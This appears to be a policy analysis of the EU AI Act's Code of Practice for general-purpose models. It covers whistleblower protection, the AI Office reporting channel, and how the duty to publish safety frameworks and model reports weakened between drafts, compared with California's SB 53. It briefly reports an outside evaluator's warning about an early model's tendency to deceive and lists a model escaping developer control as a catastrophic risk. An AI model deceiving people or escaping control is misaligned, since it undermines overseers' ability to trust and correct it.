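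The third argument for detail concerned the year between August 2025, when providers' duties began, and August 2026. In that year, the Directive did not automatically protect people who reported breaches of the Act, although it could apply if the same facts involved product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security. The Chairs could have covered this gap with a firm promise from signatories, and the lack of one was a weakness of the July text. The gap is no longer a reason to change the Code, except where a member state is late in updating its law.

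### An engineer in California

An engineer in San Francisco tests models for biological risks at a large signatory. She believes the Model Report sent to the AI Office is misleading because it leaves out the test run in which the model gave the most help. She has an American contract, and the test results are confidential.

The first draft would have required an employer to tell an employee about the AI Office's mailbox. It is doubtful that the draft would have protected her from dismissal, since she may not have been one of the "covered persons".

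The second draft would have helped her less, apart from its KPIs. It tied protection to the Directive, which probably does not cover her, and her employer had to tell only covered persons about the mailbox. If the KPIs had been kept, she could have used an anonymous internal channel, and the company's policy would have included a warning that European protection might not apply to her.

The third draft would have protected her best. She is a worker, and a missing result about biological weapons is clearly information about a systemic risk, so her employer would have broken its commitment by dismissing her for writing to the AI Office. The commitment did not cover a complaint to the company's own board or an interview with a journalist.

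The last indicator in the final text describes her situation almost exactly, including the threat of legal action over confidential material. But the company would not break a specific promise by dismissing her. She can only hope that the AI Office treats her dismissal as evidence of an unhealthy risk culture.

She may get more help from California. The state's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, protects employees who report violations of the law or specific, substantial dangers to public health. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations (METR, 2026). That is ten times the EU's threshold, so some providers with duties under Article 55 may fall outside it. Ganz and Koch criticise SB 53 for limiting catastrophic risks to certain kinds of danger. This limit may not affect her, since such a law would probably cover biological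 weapons. It is less certain that the law would protect her if she reported to a regulator in Brussels.

Pay gives an engineer another reason to hesitate before reporting. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures showing that the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. An engineer who loses her job may lose shares worth more than her salary. American whistleblower laws do not explicitly mention equity, though courts will probably let her recover it. If she is in the US on a work visa, she may also have to leave before her case is over.

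The Directive would protect a colleague with the same concern who worked at the company's Dublin office on an Irish contract, even if he knew no more about the model. He could report directly to a public authority, and if his employer later dismissed him, it would have to prove that it did so for another reason.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

According to Koivula and Koch, the Chairs recommended in the statement they published with the final text that the AI Office get its own reporting channel. In a brief published two weeks later and summarised by AIWI, The Future Society called for stronger protections and described whistleblowers as among the last guardrails against unsafe AI.

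The Commission opened its whistleblower channel for AI on 24 November 2025 (Agence Europe, *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems*, 2025). Blueprint for Free Speech welcomed the channel in *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI*, saying that it and other groups had been advocating for one "for some time".

According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the reporting channel is open to anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, and to people connected to the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. They can write in any EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. A secure inbox lets the AI Office ask further questions without learning who they are, which is useful because a first report will often lack the detail an investigator needs.

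The tool is not for the general public. A company that builds on someone else's model has a separate complaints channel, where it must identify itself and sign a form, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models*.

For the tool's first eight months, its users had little legal protection. The Commission acknowledged this, and eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes confidentiality as the "primary safeguard" in that period. Confidentiality is still the primary safeguard for the engineer in California. She can use the tool from there, and her employer can't retaliate if it doesn't know who made the report. But if only four people knew about the missing test run, the company may guess who reported it when the AI Office asks for the result.

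Koch compared the arrangement to that of American regulators, who accept tips from abroad although they can do little to protect the sender, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. His organisation, AIWI, also values the tool as a way for insiders anywhere to ask experts whether they should be worried. Koch and Ganz both advised the AI Office on the channel, so they are not outsiders endorsing it. In their guide, they want authorities to have technical experts who can evaluate reports, and to publish anonymised figures on how many reports they get, what came of them and how long they took. They think people stay silent mainly because they expect nothing to happen if they report.

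The whistleblower tool became more useful in August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, because insiders can tell the Office which ones to ask for.

### Companies' own policies

AIWI also campaigns for AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. According to *Call on AI Companies*, OpenAI was the only major AI company that had done so when the campaign began, and it had acted only after public pressure over agreements that restricted criticism by former staff. None of the companies published data on how well their channels worked. Publication is routine elsewhere, including at the chip-equipment maker ASML and the steel company Tata Steel.

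Besides the problem of secrecy, the campaigners' interviews with current and former staff suggest that many employees did not know, understand or trust their own company's reporting system. People who agree to speak to a whistleblowing group may be more dissatisfied than their colleagues, so the interviews can't show how common these problems are. The fourth indicator in Measure 8.3 would provide better evidence of that if signatories ran the surveys and shared the results.

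The final Code gave the campaign little support. It mentions a website as one way of making the policy available to workers, so a page on the company's internal network would also be enough. Job applicants and former employees, whom the Directive also protects, couldn't read that page. Outsiders couldn't check whether the policy covers reports to the AI Office, or whether it treats staff in California differently from staff in Dublin.

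Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) nevertheless uses Measure 8.3 as a standard for judging companies, alongside their records. Its entry on Anthropic notes that the company publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024 and endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It also found no publicly reported case of whistleblowing or retaliation there since the institute's previous index, in summer 2025. The lack of public cases is weak evidence of a healthy culture, because there may also be none at a company where staff are afraid to speak.

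## Publishing safety frameworks and model reports

Civil society groups wanted companies to publish their Frameworks and Model Reports as well as send them to the AI Office, because the public sees only what a company publishes about its model, while outside evaluators, employees and the AI Office each see part of what the company knows.

The Code treats disclosure to the public separately from disclosure to the AI Office and to downstream companies. In the third draft, which Digital Watch reproduces, the Chairs introduced a documentation form that marks the intended recipient of each item. Companies give downstream developers the items marked for them without being asked, but the AI Office must request its items and state the legal basis and purpose. Recipients must keep the information confidential. Under the final text, the AI Office must also keep the safety documents it receives from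 companies confidential, so it can't simply publish a Model Report.

### Why outsiders want the documents

A microbiologist who reads a published report might notice that a company's biology test was too easy to reveal anything. A journalist can compare this year's promises with last year's. An employee who knows that the published results leave out a bad one can report that specific omission.

Research on companies' safety practices also depends on what they publish. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft's safety measures with what leading companies already did, using excerpts from their public documents. A study like this can't distinguish a company that skips a precaution from one that takes it but doesn't mention it.

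In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that companies need to disclose more than technical findings. They also decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and she writes that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without telling companies how to make them. She is right that companies don't have to disclose these decisions to the public, but Measure 10.1 of the final text requires signatories to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and show them to the AI Office if it asks.

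Publishing everything also has drawbacks. A detailed description of a safeguard helps people get around it, and an attacker can use even a test score to choose a model. In November 2024, the Chairs asked readers what types and levels of transparency would increase systemic risk. A company may also write less candidly if it knows journalists will read the document. The first two drafts would have allowed companies to send the full version to the AI Office and publish a redacted one, which reduces both problems.

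### How the duty to publish changed

Measure 22 of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* committed signatories to publishing both their Frameworks and their reports on individual models. They could redact information whose release would substantially increase systemic risk, as well as sensitive commercial information if revealing it would be disproportionate to the benefit to society. The Chairs set no deadline for publication.

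Commitment 21 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* still required publication "at a minimum", but let companies publish "similar documents", such as model cards or system cards, instead of their Model Reports. The Chairs said they made this change and eased the redaction rules because providers found publication overly burdensome and thought it went beyond the Act.

The part about redaction is puzzling, because the first draft already let companies remove commercial information on almost identical terms. The real concession was allowing a substitute document, such as a system card. A redacted report keeps its structure, so readers can see roughly where something is missing. With a system card, the company chooses what to cover, and readers may not realise that the full report has a chapter on something the card omits.

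The same draft proposed deadlines in its KPIs. Companies would publish a new or updated Framework within 15 working days of sending it to the AI Office, and a Model Report within five days of releasing the model on the EU market. A third KPI set the same five-day deadline for a summary, such as a system card. A company that used all the time allowed would send a new Framework to the AI Office one week after confirming it and publish it three weeks later, ignoring public holidays. These deadlines disappeared with the other KPIs in March 2025.

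The March draft also made publication conditional. Measure II.16.1 called for companies to publish information that could improve public knowledge of systemic risks, make society more resilient to them or help detect them, but only "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation". If that condition was met, a company could comply by publishing its Framework, along with its Model Report or a summary. The summary had to describe the methods and results of the risk assessment, the reasons for releasing the model and the safeguards.

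The final text, by Samwald and colleagues, kept publication conditional and reduced what companies have to publish. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summarised versions of their safety frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safety and security mitigations. The measure no longer mentions methods or the reasons for release.

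| Text | What companies publish | When they must publish | What they can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Framework and model reports | Always; no deadline | Details that would substantially increase risk; commercial information, if revealing it is disproportionate to the public benefit |
| Second draft | Framework, and Model Reports or similar documents | Always; KPIs of 15 working days and five days | Nearly the same as in the first draft |
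| Third draft | Framework, and Model Reports or summaries of them | Where necessary for assessing and mitigating risk; no deadline | Nearly the same as in the second draft |
| Final text | Summaries of both | If and insofar as necessary, unless exempt; no deadline | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information |

The rule on commercial information also changed in the companies' favour. All three drafts required a company to weigh its commercial interest against the benefit of publication, but the final text, Measure 10.2, simply allows removals "to protect sensitive commercial information". If a test showed that a model's safeguards failed after inexpensive further training, customers would have good reason to want to know. Under the drafts, that public benefit would have counted against a redaction, but the company could now try to leave the result out as commercially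 sensitive.

### Did publication go beyond the Act?

The providers were right that Article 55 doesn't require them to publish anything. Their objection is stronger because Article 53 does require them to publish a summary of the content used to train the model. The legislators evidently knew how to require publication and didn't do so for safety reports.

Supporters replied that Article 55 requires companies to mitigate risks, and that publication is sometimes a way of doing so. For example, if a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in old software, the people who maintain the software need to know before criminals start using the model. Just before the final text came out, a coalition of civil society groups and academics argued that publishing risk-management documents was fully in line with the Act's provisions and principles, according to MLex's *Civil society, academics ask to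 enhance transparency in EU code* (2025). These arguments show that a code may ask for publication, but not that the Act requires it for every model.

The Chairs took the condition in the third draft from this argument. They said they wanted to align the commitment better with the Act, and cited the duty to assess and mitigate risks as its legal basis. A company would publish where publication served that duty. This is a respectable legal solution and better than dropping the measure, but it replaced a general rule with case-by-case decisions by the company.

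The complaint about burden is much weaker than the legal one. Signatories have to write the Model Report anyway, so publishing it adds only the work of removing sensitive passages and, if they prefer, writing a summary. In their March explanation, the Chairs called publishing these documents "a common practice in the industry". Measure 7.7 also lets companies give the AI Office its copy through a public link, so a company that publishes the whole report can satisfy both duties at once.

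Even after the change, the industry trade body CCIA Europe called the final Code overly prescriptive and said it went beyond the Act, though it acknowledged that the Chairs had streamlined the safety measures (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

### When is publication "necessary"?

Measure 10.2 depends on the word "necessary", which the glossary doesn't define. A company could argue that publication is never necessary because it can assess and mitigate its model's risks without publishing anything. On that reading the measure would have no effect, which is a good reason to reject it. The chapter also calls for interpretation in light of its purpose, and others besides the companies assess and mitigate risks. Hospitals, banks and the maintainers of widely used software can protect themselves better if they know what a new model can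 do.

The third draft supported this broader reading more clearly, because it referred to *enabling* assessment and mitigation and listed society's resilience among the purposes. The final text omits both phrases. Its condition is easier to meet in one small respect, because publication can be necessary for assessment *or* mitigation, whereas the third draft used "and".

Even when the condition applies, a company doesn't have to publish a summary of a Model Report if the model counts as similarly safe or safer compared with one already assessed. Nor does it have to publish a summary of its Framework if all its models qualify. The third draft's measure had neither exemption. A company that stays a little behind the leaders and can show that each of its models is similarly safe may therefore never have to publish a summary of its Framework, although the AI Office still receives the Framework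 itself.

The exemption for Model Reports is practical, since few people need a new summary for each minor update, but it makes compliance hard to check from outside. The signatory's argument that a model is similarly safe goes into the Model Report, which isn't public. If a signatory releases a model and publishes nothing, the model may be exempt, the signatory may have decided that publication was unnecessary, or the signatory may have broken the Code. Measure 10.2 doesn't require the signatory to say which. A one-line public notice would have solved this with almost no extra work.

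Readers of a published summary may also be unable to check whether evaluators were independent. Under the glossary, an "independent external" evaluator must not depend on the company financially, for example, but the summary doesn't have to name the evaluators or describe their part in the assessment. Under Measure 7.4, evaluators keep control over publishing their own findings, within their confidentiality agreements, so the public may learn more from them than from the company.

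### CAIDP's complaint about contact details

CAIDP wrote that the third draft required providers to disclose only "contact details", leaving any meaningful information about data, models, outcomes and governance optional.

Measure I.1.2, in the draft's Transparency section, required providers to publish contact information so that the AI Office and downstream companies could request documentation. The Chairs only "encouraged" providers to consider releasing some of that documentation to the public. CAIDP wanted to replace "are encouraged to" with "commit to" throughout the Code. The wording mattered here because a provider could consider publication, decide against it and still comply with the measure.

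But the complaint goes too far as a description of the whole draft. The Transparency section implements Article 53, which is mostly about informing authorities and downstream companies. Measure II.16.1, in a different section, provided for publishing the safety documents (Frameworks and Model Reports) on the condition described above. The Act's separate duty to publish a summary of training content also remained.

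CAIDP's point does apply to models without systemic risk. Their providers have no Model Report to publish, so the Transparency section was the only part of the Code through which the public might have learned about the models' limitations. The final *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* still concentrates on documentation for authorities and downstream companies.

### The complaint from Parliament

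The last changes to the Code, which the Commission presented in early July 2025, alarmed several groups. The European Writers' Council's *Code of Practice* described "the deletion of public transparency" and, together with human and civil rights organisations, called on Commissioner Virkkunen to restore it. The coalition that MLex covered on 7 July said only that the final version had "limited" the public transparency measures.

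Two days later, members of the European Parliament from several parties sent the Commission written questions. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*, quotes their objection to the "last-minute removal" of important parts of the Code, including public transparency. The group included Brando Benifei, who had helped lead the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, as well as Michael McNamara, Axel Voss, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak.

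The text published on 10 July contains Measure 10.2, so the word "removal" isn't accurate. The most important restriction, which makes publication depend on necessity, was already in the third draft in March, when readers could have objected to it.

But the lawmakers were right that the July text was weaker. Between March and July:

- Summaries replaced the Framework itself.
- Companies no longer had to describe their methods or their reasons for releasing a model.
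- Companies could remove sensitive commercial information without weighing it against the public benefit.
- Similarly safe models became exempt.

The lawmakers wrote a day before publication, so they may have been describing a version that had no such measure. If so, someone restored part of it within days, possibly because of the protests. The published texts can't settle this because they include only the March and July versions.

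The lawmakers also complained that Parliament had not been consulted on the changes, while most providers had "reportedly" received the full text. This matches the allegation Nemitz and Oueslati had made a few days earlier, although "reportedly" suggests that the lawmakers were repeating what they had heard. Showing the wording to companies but not to Parliament would be particularly hard to defend for a measure about what the public gets to see.

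Benifei and McNamara softened their tone after the Code's publication. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reports that they welcomed the Code as a compromise and a "first level of protection" but worried about its implementation. Benifei also said that providers had obtained important concessions and so had no excuse not to uphold the Code.

### What signatories publish

Large developers were publishing long safety documents before the Code was finished, and some of these contain more than Measure 10.2 requires. For example, in the system card it published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had advised against releasing an early version of the model because of its tendency to deceive. The final measure would not require a company to publish such advice. The third draft came closer because it required a summary to give the reasons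 for release, and a company could hardly explain its decision honestly without mentioning such a warning.

OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 reports test results and explains that the company treated the model as highly capable in biology and chemistry and added safeguards accordingly. This is easily enough for a "high-level description" of those risks. But the card's section on severe risks follows OpenAI's own framework, which did not track manipulation, so readers get no comparable result for one of the four risks that the Code makes mandatory. OpenAI may have covered manipulation in its Model Report to the AI Office, but the public can't tell.

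The first draft would have required more of both companies, since they would have had to publish the report itself. The draft's measure on reports covered methodology and a cost-benefit analysis as well as results and safeguards. System cards often describe methods in detail but rarely include a cost-benefit analysis of releasing the model. Under the second draft, both companies' cards would probably have been acceptable substitutes.

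xAI shows what the lost deadlines might have changed. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card and published a model card dated 20 August, six weeks later. It hadn't yet signed the safety chapter at launch, so it broke no promise. Under the second draft's KPI, a signatory would have had until 14 July. Under Measure 10.2, a signatory that took six weeks would miss no date, although the AI Office could argue that a summary needed to help people prepare for a model should not arrive so long after it.

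More recently, OpenAI published an overview of how it says its safety, security and transparency work matches the Code. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported on the overview on 31 July, two days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The overview helps readers find the relevant policies, but it is the company's own account of its compliance, and it can't replace a Framework or the results for a particular model under any of the four texts.

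So far, the public's access to this information has depended more on companies' publishing habits than on the Code's wording. That is reassuring as long as the habits last, but a company could cut its next system card to a few pages and still claim to meet Measure 10.2.

### California's stricter rule

A California law now makes such a retreat harder. SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework on their websites. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far they used outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.

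A developer must publish whether or not it thinks publication is necessary. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. If it materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Violations can cost up to $1 million each.

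On timing and redaction, California's requirement is closer to the Code's second draft than to its final text. Several of the largest signatories have to publish these documents for California anyway, which undermines the argument that publication is too burdensome. Europeans can read the documents too, and a company could use them to satisfy Measure 10.2.

But SB 53 covers fewer risks than the Code. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with biological and similar weapons, a model that escapes its developer's control, and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It doesn't include large-scale manipulation or a human hacker who uses a model as a tool. The Code covers both, so a report written only for California would leave out results that a European reader might want.

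The law also covers fewer companies. Its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and its computing threshold is higher than the EU's. A smaller European developer could have a model with systemic risk under the AI Act but no duties under the California law. Publication of a summary of its safety report would then depend on Measure 10.2, under which the developer itself first judges what is necessary to publish.
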